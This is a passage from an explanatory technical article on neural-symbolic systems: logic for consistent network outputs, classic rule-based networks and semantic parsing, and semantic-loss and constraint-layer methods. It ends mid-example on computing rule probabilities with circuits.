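# Neural-symbolic systems and logically consistent outputs, from propositional rules to ordinary language

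## What it means for a network's outputs to be logically consistent

Neural-symbolic (or "neurosymbolic") systems are computer programs that combine a neural network with formal logic. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which training tunes until the outputs fit a set of examples. Formal logic is an exact notation for statements, with exact rules for what follows from them. Networks can handle photographs, sensor readings and ordinary language, for which nobody can write down complete rules, but their outputs can contradict one another or break rules that people do know. Researchers have attached logic to networks in many ways to fix this. De Smet and De Raedt (2025), in *Defining Neurosymbolic AI*, tabulate more than twenty such systems and describe each as a logic, which determines which combinations of true and false are acceptable, and a set of weights,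 usually from a network, for how strongly to believe each combination.

### A network that contradicts itself

Suppose a network receives one statement at a time and returns a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the statement is to be true. It gives 0.9 to "Rex is a dog", 0.9 to "every dog is an animal" and 0.3 to "Rex is an animal". If a score above one half counts as "yes", the answers are yes, yes and no, which cannot all be right. This can happen because the network computes each score separately. The scores are also inconsistent as probabilities. If each of the first two statements has a 0.1 probability of being false, the probability that both are true is at least 0.8. Rex is an animal whenever both are true, so the third score should be at least 0.8.

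Real models sometimes give logically inconsistent answers. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), a survey of reasoning in language models (networks that learn from text), cites an example from Mitchell and colleagues in 2022. The question-answering model Macaw answered yes to "Is a sparrow a bird?" and "Does a bird have feet?", but no to "Does a sparrow have feet?"

Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, measured the failure across three families of openly available models, with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, that had learned only to predict the next word. Their test items resemble the Rex example ("A Golden Retriever is a dog", "Every dog is a mammal"). The researchers turn each word prediction into a probability that the statement holds, then add up the probabilities of every combination of true and false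 that obeys the rule. Three statements allow eight combinations, and only one of them (true, true, false) breaks the rule "if both premises, then the conclusion". Coin flips would therefore obey it with probability 7/8, or 0.875. If we treat the Rex network's three scores as independent, it obeys the rule with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.433, which is much worse than coin flips.

By that measure, the smallest model in Google's Gemma 3 family did better than coin flips on 81.0% of these three-statement items, and the 12-billion-parameter model on 40.4%. The drop does not show that larger models reason worse, as Richardson and colleagues caution. On the simpler rule that a specific fact implies a broader one, the smallest Gemma 3 model usually gave the broader statement the higher probability, while the largest usually favoured the specific one. A next-word probability partly measures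 which word a writer would choose, even after Richardson and colleagues rescale it to correct for this. But two statements that differ only by a "not" should get opposite verdicts regardless of word choice, and no model in the study did better than coin flips on more than about 23% of those items.

### Statements, objects and what follows from them

Propositional logic deals with whole statements. Letters stand for statements, and connectives join them: "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if ... then" (→). A truth assignment makes each letter true or false, which fixes the value of every longer formula. The formula D → A is false only when D is true and A is false, so "if Rex is a dog, then Rex is an animal" counts as true when Rex is a cat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) therefore says that the arrow only roughly corresponds to the English phrase.

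Premises entail a conclusion when the conclusion is true in every situation in which all the premises are true. In propositional logic, the situations are truth assignments. Let D stand for "Rex is a dog", E for "every dog is an animal" and A for "Rex is an animal". An assignment can make D and E true and A false, because in propositional logic these are three unrelated letters, so accepting the first two sentences and denying the third doesn't count as a contradiction. Adding the rule (D ∧ E) → A by hand, or replacing E with D → A, restores the contradiction, but every other dog then needs its own rule.

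First-order logic represents the parts of a statement. It has names for objects (rex), predicates for properties (Dog, Animal) and for relations between objects (Owns), and two quantifiers, "for all" (∀) and "there is" (∃). "Every dog is an animal" becomes ∀x (Dog(x) → Animal(x)), meaning that for every object x, if x is a dog then x is an animal. A situation is now an interpretation, which consists of a collection of objects, called the domain, and a meaning for each symbol in that domain, such as which object "rex" names and which objects count as dogs.

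With this notation, the Rex answers do conflict. In any interpretation where Dog(rex) and the rule are both true, the object named "rex" is among the dogs and all the dogs are among the animals, so Animal(rex) is also true. Dog(rex) and the rule therefore entail Animal(rex), and no interpretation makes both of them and ¬Animal(rex) true. A set of statements is consistent when at least one interpretation makes them all true, so these three are inconsistent. Entailment can be tested the same way, because premises entail a conclusion exactly when the premises and the conclusion's negation are inconsistent together. Many solvers, which are programs that decide such questions or search for such interpretations, use this test.

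People cannot inspect every interpretation, since there are infinitely many. They write derivations instead. A derivation is a finite list of steps in which an inference rule licenses each line that is not a premise:

1. ∀x (Dog(x) → Animal(x)), a premise.
2. Dog(rex), a premise.
3. Dog(rex) → Animal(rex), from line 1. What holds of everything holds of Rex.
4. Animal(rex), from lines 2 and 3. The name of this rule is modus ponens: from "if P then Q" and P, conclude Q.

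A computer can check such a list line by line without knowing what a dog is. The value of this check depends on whether the inference rules are sound and complete. Rules are sound if the premises entail every conclusion that can be derived from them, and complete if every entailed conclusion has a derivation. The standard rules for first-order logic are both (Kurt Gödel published the proof of completeness in 1930). Soundness matters more for a reasoning program, because an incomplete program misses some conclusions, but an unsound one can produce false conclusions from true information (*Automated Reasoning*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001).

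In classical logic, any conclusion follows from premises that contain both a statement and its negation. No situation makes all the premises true, so the conclusion is trivially true in every situation in which they are. Logicians call this explosion. If an engineer gave the Rex network's three answers as premises to a sound and complete prover, it could prove any statement, even one unrelated to Rex. A contradiction among a model's answers therefore matters much more once a program reasons from those answers. Some logics, called paraconsistent, block explosion, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as essential to the match between derivation and entailment in classical logic.

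### Three different aims

Researchers use "consistency" for at least three things, and a system can achieve one of them without the others.

One aim is for a single output to obey given rules. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (Derkinderen, Manhaeve and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of an alarm that should sound if and only if there is a burglary or an earthquake. A designer can train three networks, one each for alarm, burglary and earthquake, and add a training penalty whenever their outputs disagree with the rule. The rule is then soft, because the trained networks may still break it on a new video. Alternatively, the designer can train only the burglary and earthquake networks and compute the alarm from their outputs. This makes the rule hard, meaning the system cannot break it.

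Another aim is for a network's answers to agree with one another. Macaw had been given no rules to follow, but its answers about the sparrow, produced one question at a time, contradicted one another. This kind of agreement includes giving the same answer to two wordings of a question and opposite answers to a question and its negation.

The remaining aim is for a conclusion to come with a valid derivation, which requires much more than the absence of conflict. "Rex owns a bicycle" is consistent with "Rex is a dog" because both could be true, but neither can be derived from the other. A model can also produce a valid derivation and still give inconsistent answers. For example, it may write out the four lines above without error, then say no when asked in a new conversation whether Rex is an animal.

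None of the three guarantees that an answer is true. When the burglary network misses a burglar, the hard-wired alarm stays silent and still obeys its rule. A model that denies all three Rex statements is consistent, because all three could be false together (if Rex were a stone and some dog were not an animal). The argument "every dog is a reptile; Rex is a dog; so Rex is a reptile" has the same derivation as the correct one. A valid derivation rules out only the case in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false, and the premises come from the network, a person or a text, any of which may be wrong.

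A consistency test does not require knowing the correct answers. Someone who sees that Macaw's three replies conflict knows that at least one is false without knowing anything about sparrows. The test does not identify which one, though, and a system that makes the replies agree may do so by discarding a true one.

### How hard the question is to settle

A computer can always settle entailment in propositional logic by trying every truth assignment. With n letters there are 2^n assignments, so 20 letters give about a million, which a computer can check easily, and 300 letters give more than 10^90, which is far too many to check. Cleverer methods avoid most of this work on many problems, but the worst cases still look hard because propositional entailment is co-NP-complete. Roughly, co-NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "no" has a short certificate that a computer can check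 quickly. Here the certificate is an assignment that makes the premises true and the conclusion false. "Complete" means that every problem in the class can be recast as this one, so a fast method for entailment would give a fast method for the whole class. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* lists as unresolved whether every "yes" also has a short certificate. Most theorists expect that it does not, in which case some entailments have no short derivation.

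Restricting the logical language does not necessarily make reasoning easier. *Can Large Language Models Learn Formal Logic?* (2025) considers formulas whose only connective is "if ... then". Any set of these formulas is consistent, because they are all true when every letter is true. Deciding whether one formula follows from others is still co-NP-complete. Checking that statements do not contradict each other can therefore be much easier than checking that one follows from the others, and a system that does the first efficiently has not necessarily done the second.

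Entailment is harder to check in first-order logic, because a domain may be infinite, leaving no finite list of situations to try. A program can generate derivations one after another, and if the premises entail the conclusion, completeness ensures that it eventually reaches a derivation of it. If they do not, the search may never show this, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* explains. Logicians call such a problem semi-decidable. For example, suppose the premises are "Rex is a dog" and "every dog has a mother who is a dog", and the question is whether Rex is a cat. A simple search derives that Rex's mother is a dog, then that her mother is a dog, and so on without end. A better prover can detect that this search is futile, but Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do so in all cases.

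In practice, a prover therefore stops when it finds a proof, establishes that none exists, or runs out of time or memory. The last outcome leaves the question open, so reporting it as a "no" is a guess. If the domain is finite and known, designers can make the problem decidable by grounding, which replaces each quantified rule with propositional instances for the particular objects. This increases the number of formulas, and the result covers only those objects.

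### What a guarantee covers

Papers in this field often say that a method guarantees consistent outputs. The guarantee is always relative to the formalised rules and an interpretation of their symbols. If an engineer replaces the word "Dog" with "P17" everywhere, every step of a derivation remains valid. Whether the formulas are true of the world depends on which things the domain contains and which of them count as P17. If a hot dog is listed as a dog, a system with the rule that all dogs are animals will validly derive the false conclusion that the hot dog is an animal.

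Interpreting a rule also involves choosing a logic. De Smet and De Raedt use the formula happy → (coffee ∨ publication), which says that happiness requires a coffee or a publication. Suppose "happy" has the value 1 and the other two have 0.5 each. In one common fuzzy logic, where statements can be partly true, the two halves add up to 1 and the formula is completely true. If the same numbers are independent probabilities, there is a 0.25 chance of neither a coffee nor a publication, so the formula holds with probability 0.75. A designer who reports that a network's outputs satisfy the rule therefore has to say under which interpretation.

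Systems can also differ in how they treat missing facts. Suppose a system has the dog rule and the fact Dog(rex), and is asked whether Tom is an animal. In first-order logic, neither Animal(tom) nor its negation follows, so the answer is "unknown". Logic programming, a family of languages in which the rules themselves are the program, usually treats whatever the program cannot prove as false, so the answer is "no". Derkinderen and colleagues note that two systems can use identical formulas and still differ in this way.

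When the rules start out as English sentences, a person or program must first translate them into logic, and a solver's guarantee covers only the translated rules. Suppose the translator reverses "every dog is an animal" and writes ∀x (Animal(x) → Dog(x)). Given that formula and Dog(rex), a sound and complete solver will report that Animal(rex) does not follow, which is correct for the formula but not for the original English rule.

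## Networks wired from rules and grammars that produced formulas, before 2016

Current neural-symbolic systems draw on two older lines of research. Some researchers built logical rules into neural networks, while others used grammar to turn English sentences into first-order formulas that a theorem prover could reason from. The networks could learn from examples but handled relations between objects poorly. The grammar-based systems handled relations, but their provers had almost no background knowledge about the world.

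### Units that compute "and" and "or"

The first line of work begins with *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943), by the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts. It describes a simplified nerve cell that at any moment either fires or does not, so its firing can stand for a statement that is either true or false. The cell fires when the number of active connections from other cells exceeds a fixed threshold, unless an active inhibitory connection blocks it.

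In the modern version, each input is 1 or 0 and each connection has a weight. The unit multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the results and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds the threshold. If two inputs each have weight 1, a threshold of 1.5 makes the unit compute "and", because the sum exceeds it only when both inputs are 1. A threshold of 0.5 makes it compute "or", because either input is enough. One input with weight −1 and a threshold of −0.5 gives "not". In the 1943 model, a weight was the number of connections. With a threshold of 1, one connection from each of two cells gives "and", and two from each give "or".

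McCulloch and Pitts proved that every network of such cells without loops computes a propositional formula about which inputs fired and when. They also proved that a network exists for every such formula except those that are true when all their parts are false, such as D → A. Their cells cannot fire without input, so a network for one of these formulas needs an added input that is always on.

McCulloch and Pitts used the method to model an illusion in which a cold object that touches the skin briefly feels hot. Their heat cell fires if the warmth receptor has just fired, or if the cold receptor fired three steps ago and then stopped. Their cold cell fires if the cold receptor fired in both of the last two steps. Designing a network this way requires knowing the formula in advance. McCulloch and Pitts assumed that connections never change, and dealt with learning only by showing that some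 fixed network with loops would behave the same way as a network that learns.

### Rules as starting weights

By the late 1980s researchers could train networks of several layers with backpropagation, which works out how much each weight contributed to an error and adjusts that weight slightly. Towell and Shavlik (1994), in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, combined this training with hand-written rules in a system named KBANN. An expert writes the rules, KBANN converts them into a network that gives the same answers, and backpropagation then adjusts the network on examples.

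Each KBANN rule has one conclusion and a list of conditions that must all hold. Conditions that come from the data become input units, final conclusions become output units, and intermediate conclusions become hidden units in between. A unit's output is 1/(1 + e^−(s − b)), where s is the weighted sum of its inputs and b, the bias, acts as a smooth threshold. Suppose the rule is that an object is a bird if it has feathers, a beak and wings. With a weight of 4 on each feature and a bias of 10, an object with all three features gives s = 12 and an output of 0.88. An object with only two gives s = 8 and an output of 0.12. If outputs above one half count as "yes", the unit follows the rule.

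When two rules have the same conclusion, KBANN gives each rule its own "and" unit and joins them with an "or" unit, because a single unit can't compute both rules correctly. Suppose A follows from B and C together, and also from D and E together. For one unit to compute this, the weights of B and C must add up to more than the threshold, and so must those of D and E. All four weights then add up to more than twice the threshold, so the weights of either B and D or C and E must also add up to more than the threshold. The unit would then fire when only that pair is true, even though neither rule applies.

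KBANN then adds input features that the rules do not mention, and zero-weight links between neighbouring layers, so that training can learn connections the rules leave out. These additions also allow training to undo a rule. Suppose the examples include cloth toys with feathers, beaks and wings, all labelled "not a bird". Backpropagation can change the weight on the "made of cloth" input from 0 to −4. For a toy, s is now 8 and the output 0.12, so the network correctly breaks the original rule. But mislabelled examples could weaken a correct rule in the same way. After the first step the rule exists only as ordinary weights, and training has no term that penalises departures from it.

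Towell and Shavlik wanted this freedom because they assumed that the expert's rules were only approximately correct. On two problems in molecular biology, KBANN's networks classified new examples better than methods that learned from examples alone, and better than other methods that combined rules with examples. They did well even when the rules contained a good deal of misinformation. These results measure accuracy and don't show which rules a trained network follows. To find that out, someone has to extract the rules from the network, and Towell and Shavlik proposed a method for this in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*. The extracted rules closely matched the accuracy of the network they came from, but the two could still give different answers, so a property proved of the rules need not hold for the network.

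*The connectionist inductive learning and logic programming system* (Garcez and Zaverucha, 1999), or CILP, builds a neural network from a propositional logic program. Each rule gets a hidden unit that computes "and" over its conditions, and each conclusion gets an output unit that computes "or" over its rules. The outputs feed back into the inputs, so each pass can build on the conclusions of the last. For example, with the rules "alarm if burglary" and "police if alarm", and a burglary as input, the first pass switches on "alarm", the second switches on "police", and further passes change nothing. For suitable programs, the network as first wired settles on exactly the conclusions that the program supports. But CILP also learns by backpropagation, as França (2012) describes, and training may break this correspondence.

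### Rooms, relations and the binding problem

KBANN accepted only propositional rules because, as Towell and Shavlik explained, the learning algorithms of the time could not handle variables. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, had already criticized neural networks for a "unary or even propositional fixation" in *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism* (McCarthy, 1987; published in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in 1988). A unary predicate, such as Dog(x), describes a single object. McCarthy's example was a network that identified a room from features such as whether it contained a stove, so every input described that one room.

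McCarthy asked how such a network could learn what a butler's pantry is, namely a room that lies between the kitchen and the dining room. In first-order logic this takes one line:

∀x ∀y ∀z ((Kitchen(y) ∧ DiningRoom(z) ∧ Between(x, y, z)) → Pantry(x))

The room network has no input for "between", and McCarthy thought that engineers might have to discard it and build another. An engineer could ground the rule, with one input for every ordered combination of three different rooms. A house with ten rooms needs 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 inputs for "between" alone, and an eleventh room adds 270 more. McCarthy wanted elaboration tolerance, his term for the ability of a representation to take in new facts without a rebuild. A person who hears that Q stands for a "ch" sound in romanised Chinese can use the fact at once. NETtalk, a network that turned written English into speech, learned pronunciation by adjusting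 some 20,000 weights, and there was no obvious place in it to add such a fact.

The complaint stems from the variable-binding problem. To apply a rule with variables, a system must keep track of which object currently fills which place. Suppose a network has one unit each for John, Mary, the book, the giver, the recipient and the gift. "John gives Mary the book" and "Mary gives John the book" both switch on all six units, although only the first sentence makes Mary the owner. Lehnert (1988), in a commentary printed alongside McCarthy's, argued similarly that the room network could identify a room from its furniture because it associated the two, but could not represent how they were related.

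In *From Simple Associations to Systematic Reasoning*, Lokendra Shastri and Venkat Ajjanagadde (1990) proposed SHRUTI, a system that uses timing to bind units together. Its units fire in a repeating rhythm, and two units that fire at the same point in the cycle are bound. For "John gives Mary the book", the units for John and the giver fire at one moment, those for Mary and the recipient at a second, and those for the book and the gift at a third. The rule that recipients own what they receive is a set of fixed links from "recipient" to "owner" and from "gift" to "thing owned". Activity keeps its timing as it passes along the links, so "owner" starts to fire in step with Mary. The same wiring works for any giver, recipient and gift, without grounding the rule.

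In the report's abstract, they wrote that such a network could encode millions of facts and rules and still draw inferences within hundreds of milliseconds. It is fast because it follows all the links at once, so the time needed to reach a conclusion depends on the length of its chain of rules, not on how many other rules there are. But SHRUTI supports only a certain class of inferences, not all of first-order logic. It can also keep only a limited number of objects apart, because each needs a distinct firing time within one cycle of the rhythm.

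Other researchers avoided variables. França, Zaverucha and Garcez (2013), in *Fast Relational Learning using Bottom Clause Propositionalization with Artificial Neural Networks*, converted groups of relations into yes-or-no features before training. For McCarthy's house, a feature might be "this room adjoins a kitchen". An ordinary network can learn from such features, but it can use only the relations that the conversion turned into features. *Fewer epistemological challenges for connectionism*, a reply to McCarthy seventeen years after his commentary, conceded that progress had been slow but expressed optimism about neural-symbolic methods.

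### From a sentence to its formula

The second line of research, which began in linguistics and philosophy, could handle variables. Around 1970 the logician Richard Montague argued that the meaning of an English sentence could be defined as exactly as that of a logical formula. His approach was compositional, which means that the meaning of a phrase depends only on the meanings of its parts and on how the grammar combines them. A program given the grammar and the meanings of the words can therefore compute formulas for new sentences.

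The usual tool is the lambda calculus, a notation for functions. The expression λx.Dog(x) is a function that takes an object and returns the statement that it is a dog. Some words take functions as their inputs. "Every dog is an animal" goes as follows:

1. "dog" is λx.Dog(x), and "is an animal", taken here as one unit, is λx.Animal(x).
2. "every" is λP.λQ.∀x (P(x) → Q(x)). It takes two properties, P and Q, and returns the statement that everything with the first has the second.
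3. The grammar joins "every" to "dog". Putting the meaning of "dog" in place of P gives λQ.∀x (Dog(x) → Q(x)), the meaning of "every dog".
4. The grammar joins "every dog" to "is an animal". Putting the second property in place of Q gives ∀x (Dog(x) → Animal(x)).

The result is the rule from the Rex example. With "some" in place of "every", the entry is λP.λQ.∃x (P(x) ∧ Q(x)), and the same steps give ∃x (Dog(x) ∧ Animal(x)).

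Montague's grammar covered only a fragment of English. Handling newspaper text took decades of further work on dictionaries, grammars and parsers, the programs that find a sentence's grammatical structure. Johan Bos wrote one of the best-known systems, Boxer. In *Is there a place for logic in recognizing textual entailment?* (2014), Bos explains that Boxer takes its input from a statistical parser whose grammatical categories determine what each word can combine with. Boxer then needs meanings only for the individual words, which it combines by applying them to one another as functions. It also works out what pronouns refer to and settles the scope of quantifiers. "Every dog chased a cat" can mean that each dog chased some cat or that all of them chased the same one, and each reading has its own formula. Boxer mostly chooses the scope by word order. Bos had never found a pair in the standard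 entailment tests where the correct scope mattered.

The English Resource Grammar, which linguists wrote largely by hand, leaves the question of scope open. Its output lists the parts of the meaning together with the limits on how they may fit together, and another program must choose a reading before a prover can use it. (Researchers later used this grammar to check language models.)

Boxer's output for "John thinks that Mary smokes" shows how much detail such a formula can need. Bos adds an extra place to each predicate for the situation in which it holds, and treats events as objects. With some of the letters changed, the formula is:

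∃w ∃j ∃m ∃e ∃p ∃f (John(w, j) ∧ Mary(w, m) ∧ Think(w, e) ∧ Agent(w, e, j) ∧ Theme(w, e, p) ∧ Smoke(p, f) ∧ Agent(p, f, m))

Here w is the actual world and p is the situation that John has in mind. The thinking happens in w and the smoking in p, so it does not follow that Mary really smokes. It should follow from "John knows that Mary smokes", so Bos adds a rule for "know" that makes the two situations the same. He uses a similar rule for "say", which suits most newspaper reports but fails when the speaker is lying.

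### A theorem prover on ordinary text

Researchers could test the whole chain on textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one short text follows from another. Bos and Markert (2005), in *Recognising Textual Entailment with Logical Inference*, converted both texts into formulas and gave them to a first-order theorem prover. They also ran a model builder, which looks for an interpretation that makes the first text true and the second false. The two programs run side by side because a prover alone may search forever. Neither program can settle some cases, such as those where the only counterexamples have infinite domains.

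Bos developed this work into a system named Nutcracker and reported its results in 2014. Without any added knowledge, it found proofs for 61 of 3,200 pairs, and 54 of those proofs were correct. Its coverage, the share of pairs for which it found a proof, was 1.9%. Its selective accuracy, the share of those proofs that were correct, was 88.5%. Its yield, the share of all pairs for which it found a correct proof, was 1.7%.

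Bos blames the low coverage on missing background knowledge. One pair asks whether "Mark David Chapman killed Lennon" follows from a sentence saying that Lennon was murdered by Chapman. The grammar gives active and passive sentences equivalent formulas, so the passive is not a problem. But "murder" and "kill" are unrelated symbols in the prover until someone adds the rule that murdering is killing. Bos took such rules from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and found 12 more proofs, 11 of them correct. WordNet rules together with rules for verbs such as "know" gave 21 extra proofs, 18 of them correct. Rules that a program had learned from example pairs, such as "having a role as someone implies playing the part of that person", gave 52, of which 46 were correct. Even if none of these gains overlap, the total is 146 proofs, fewer than 5% of the pairs.

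Bill MacCartney and colleagues had offered a different explanation in 2006, arguing that programs could accurately translate few of the sentences into logic. Bos replied that his parser and Boxer produced a formula for nearly 98% of the examples, but he acknowledged that many of the formulas might be wrong and that nobody had a collection of correct ones to check them against. The extra proofs are better evidence for his view, since added knowledge raised coverage with little change in accuracy. But they closed so little of the gap that translation errors could still account for part of it.

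A translation error can also produce false proofs. If the system translates "fan" as an admirer in "a fan is a useful instrument", and has a rule that people are not instruments, the first text contradicts the rule. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the prover would then report an entailment whatever the second text was. Bos therefore recommends checking each text for consistency, and then the two together, before testing for entailment.

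Some researchers worked more directly with the words. The NatLog system, which MacCartney described in 2009, turned the first text into the second through a series of small edits, such as replacing "murdered" with "killed", and judged how each edit changed the meaning. Bos reports that it had lower precision than Nutcracker but found many more entailments, although it could not handle texts longer than one sentence. Abzianidze, in *A Pure Logic-Based Approach to Natural Reasoning*, built a prover whose formulas resemble English phrases. On one entailment dataset, its overall accuracy was comparable to that of the best systems of the time, and its precision was almost perfect. It was reliable enough that Abzianidze used it to find doubtful items in the dataset.

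## Propositional rules as training penalties and as output layers, from 2018

KBANN set a network's starting weights from an expert's rules, but later training could move the network away from them. From 2018, researchers increasingly applied rules to a network's outputs instead. A training penalty discourages outputs that break a rule, and an extra output layer can make such outputs impossible. Both methods usually depend on the total probability that the network assigns to outputs that obey the rule.

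### From a rule to a penalty

Suppose a network in a self-driving car takes a camera image and outputs three probabilities: 0.9 that the light is green (G), 0.8 that the road is clear (C) and 0.3 that the car should move forward (F). The designer's rule is (G ∧ C) → F. If every probability above 0.5 counts as true, the output is G, C and not F, which breaks the rule.

As with the Rex statements, this is the only one of the eight combinations that breaks the rule. If the probabilities are independent, it has probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504. The other seven have a total probability of 0.496, which is the rule probability, Z. Computer scientists call this calculation weighted model counting because it adds up the combinations that satisfy the rule, each weighted by its probability.

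Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, which appeared at a conference in 2018, turned Z into a training penalty:

semantic loss = −log Z

In the example, the loss is −log 0.496, or about 0.70 with natural logarithms. It is 0 when Z is 1 and grows without limit as Z approaches 0. Training multiplies it by a weight the designer chooses and adds the result to the ordinary loss, which measures errors on labelled examples.

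Other functions of Z also fall as Z rises, but Xu and colleagues chose the logarithm because they could prove that only this function, up to a constant factor, meets a short list of requirements. For example, a stricter rule must never have a lower loss than a looser one, and a rule consisting of a single statement must have the same loss as an ordinary label for that statement. It follows that two logically equivalent formulas always have the same loss. Fuzzy logics lack this property. One of them multiplies truth values to compute "and", so if "green" has the value 0.9, "green and green" has the value 0.81. When Xu and colleagues tried a fuzzy version of the rule "exactly one class is correct", one way of writing it always had the value 1, so training could not improve it, and another always had a value less than 0.01 away from 1.

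### Obeying a rule for the wrong reason

The penalty falls whenever Z rises. Raising "forward" from 0.3 to 0.6 brings Z to 0.712 and the penalty to 0.34, while lowering "green" from 0.9 to 0.5 brings Z to 0.72 and the penalty to 0.33. The second change reduces the penalty slightly more, even if the light in the picture is plainly green. Backpropagation makes both kinds of change at once. At the starting values, the penalty falls at a rate of 1.45 per unit of increase in "forward", 1.27 per unit of decrease in "clear" and 1.13 per unit of decrease in "green". Only the ordinary loss, on images with labels for the light and the road, works against the decreases in "clear" and "green".

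Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Loss Functions for Neuro-Symbolic Structured Prediction*, trained a network to generate Super Mario Bros. levels, with a penalty for breaking rules about how the tiles of a pipe fit together, such as "if this is a top-left pipe tile, the tile below must be a left body tile". When the penalty was heavy, the network satisfied the rules by generating levels without pipes. They fixed this by training without the penalty until the network produced sensible levels, then gradually increasing the penalty's weight. The resulting network produced almost twice as many valid levels as one trained without the penalty, and kept about 82% of the pipe tiles.

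### What the penalty achieved

A penalty that needs no labels can help a network learn from unlabelled data. In a task with ten classes, the rule "exactly one class is correct" has a low Z when the network spreads its probability over several classes and a high Z when it concentrates it on one. Xu and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, with labels for only 100 of the training images. The network scored 78.5% without the penalty and 98.4% with it. But a standard penalty on uncertain predictions, which involves no logic, reached 96.3%, so most of the gain came from pushing the network towards confident predictions. With labels for all the images, the rule made no real difference (99.34% against 99.36%).

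The penalty mattered more when the outputs had to form a structure. In one task, a small network received a 4-by-4 grid with some connections missing and had to mark the shortest path between two points. Without the penalty, it got 85.9% of the individual connections right, but only 7.0% of its outputs formed a path between the two points, and 5.6% were exactly correct. With the penalty, 69.9% were valid paths and 28.5% were exactly correct, while accuracy on individual connections fell slightly, to 83.1%. In another task, a network saw how a person ranked six types of sushi and had to predict the person's ranking of four others. With the penalty, valid rankings rose from 2.7% to 55.3% of outputs and exactly correct ones from 1.0% to 13.6%, so most of the valid rankings were still wrong.

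The method has also helped with text. Ahmed and colleagues (2024) trained a network to find people, organisations and other entities in documents, and the relations between them. The rules listed which kinds of entity each relation can join. With 75 labelled examples per relation on a collection of mixed-genre text, the method raised F1, a score that penalises both missed and false relations, from 33.0 to 38.5. A fuzzy version of the same rules reached 37.4, so treating the logic exactly added only about one point.

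### Why a penalty gives no guarantee

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the total loss on the training examples, trading rule violations off against other errors. After training, nothing checks the rule on new images. Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, add that violations are a particular risk on inputs far from the training data, where a safety rule may also matter most.

Even when the rule probability is fairly high, the network's most likely output can break the rule. Suppose the three probabilities are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3. Z, the total probability of outputs that obey the rule, is then 0.552, but it is spread over seven combinations. The most likely single output is still "green, clear, don't move", which breaks the rule and has probability 0.448.

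### Building the rule into the output

An output layer can enforce simple rules with very little computation. *Coherent Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification Networks* (Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz, 2020) addresses tasks whose classes form a hierarchy, with rules such as "if dog, then animal". Its layer sits on top of an ordinary network and replaces each class's score with the highest score among that class and the classes below it. If the network gives "dog" 0.9 and "animal" 0.3, the layer raises "animal" to 0.9, so no threshold can accept "dog" and reject "animal". The layer always resolves such conflicts in favour of the more specific class, so if "dog" is wrong, "animal" may become wrong too. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz later covered a wider family of rules in *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints* (2021).

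Hoernle, Karampatsis and colleagues (2021), in *MultiplexNet*, handled a larger range of rules by rewriting each one as a list of alternatives joined by "or". The traffic rule becomes ¬G ∨ ¬C ∨ F, so the network has three output branches: one fixes "green" as false, one fixes "clear" as false and one fixes "forward" as true. The network selects one branch, and every branch obeys the rule. The survey *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* (2022) explains that the alternatives can also contain arithmetic, such as a limit on a car's speed. The drawback is the number of branches, since every permitted path in the path task is a separate alternative. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, estimate that rules for finding paths can require trillions.

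For rules that consist only of numerical limits, Min and Azizan move an illegal output to a nearby legal one. Suppose a network outputs the numbers 3 and 5, and the rule requires the first to be at least as large as the second. Their layer changes both to 4. Their formula for this step handles several limits at once, provided that the limits can all hold together, are independent and are not too numerous for the number of outputs. They also proved that a network with this layer can still approximate any function that stays within the limits.

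The semantic probabilistic layer of Ahmed and colleagues (2022) accepts any propositional rule. It takes the probability of every combination, multiplies it by 1 if the combination obeys the rule and by 0 if not, and divides the result by Z so that the probabilities again add up to 1. For the car, this gives:

| Green | Clear | Forward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 0.216 | 0.435 |
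| yes | yes | no | 0.504 | 0 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.054 | 0.109 |
| yes | no | no | 0.126 | 0.254 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.024 | 0.048 |
| no | yes | no | 0.056 | 0.113 |
| no | no | yes | 0.006 | 0.012 |
| no | no | no | 0.014 | 0.028 |

The layer changes the most likely output from "green, clear, don't move", which breaks the rule, to "green, clear, move", which obeys it. The probability of "move" rises from 0.30 to 0.60, while "green" falls from 0.90 to 0.80 and "clear" from 0.80 to 0.60. The layer has no information about the image beyond what the network supplied. If the network was right not to move but had missed a pedestrian, the layer turns a contradictory output into a consistent but dangerous one. The correct answer in that case, "green, not clear, don't move", comes second with a probability of 0.254.

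The program also has to choose a whole combination of statements rather than judge each one separately. Suppose a rule requires exactly one of three classes, and after the division their probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. A threshold of 0.5 would reject all three and break the rule.

The layer also changes the training loss to −log(q/Z), where q is the probability that the network gives to the correct combination before the division. Training therefore raises the correct combination's share of Z but doesn't push Z itself towards 1. Without the layer, the trained network may break the rule as often as an ordinary one. Ahmed and colleagues can also feed the layer a weighted mixture of several sets of independent probabilities, which lets the network represent outputs that depend on each other. For example, it can represent that either the road is clear and the car should move, or the road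 is blocked and the car should not.

### Computing Z with circuits

Because the number of combinations doubles with each added statement, programs rewrite the rule as a circuit that avoids listing them. For the car, the rewriting splits the problem into cases:

1. If the light is not green, the rule holds whatever the other two values are. This case has probability 0.1.
2. If the light is green and the road is not clear, the rule also holds. Given a green light, this case has probability 0.2.
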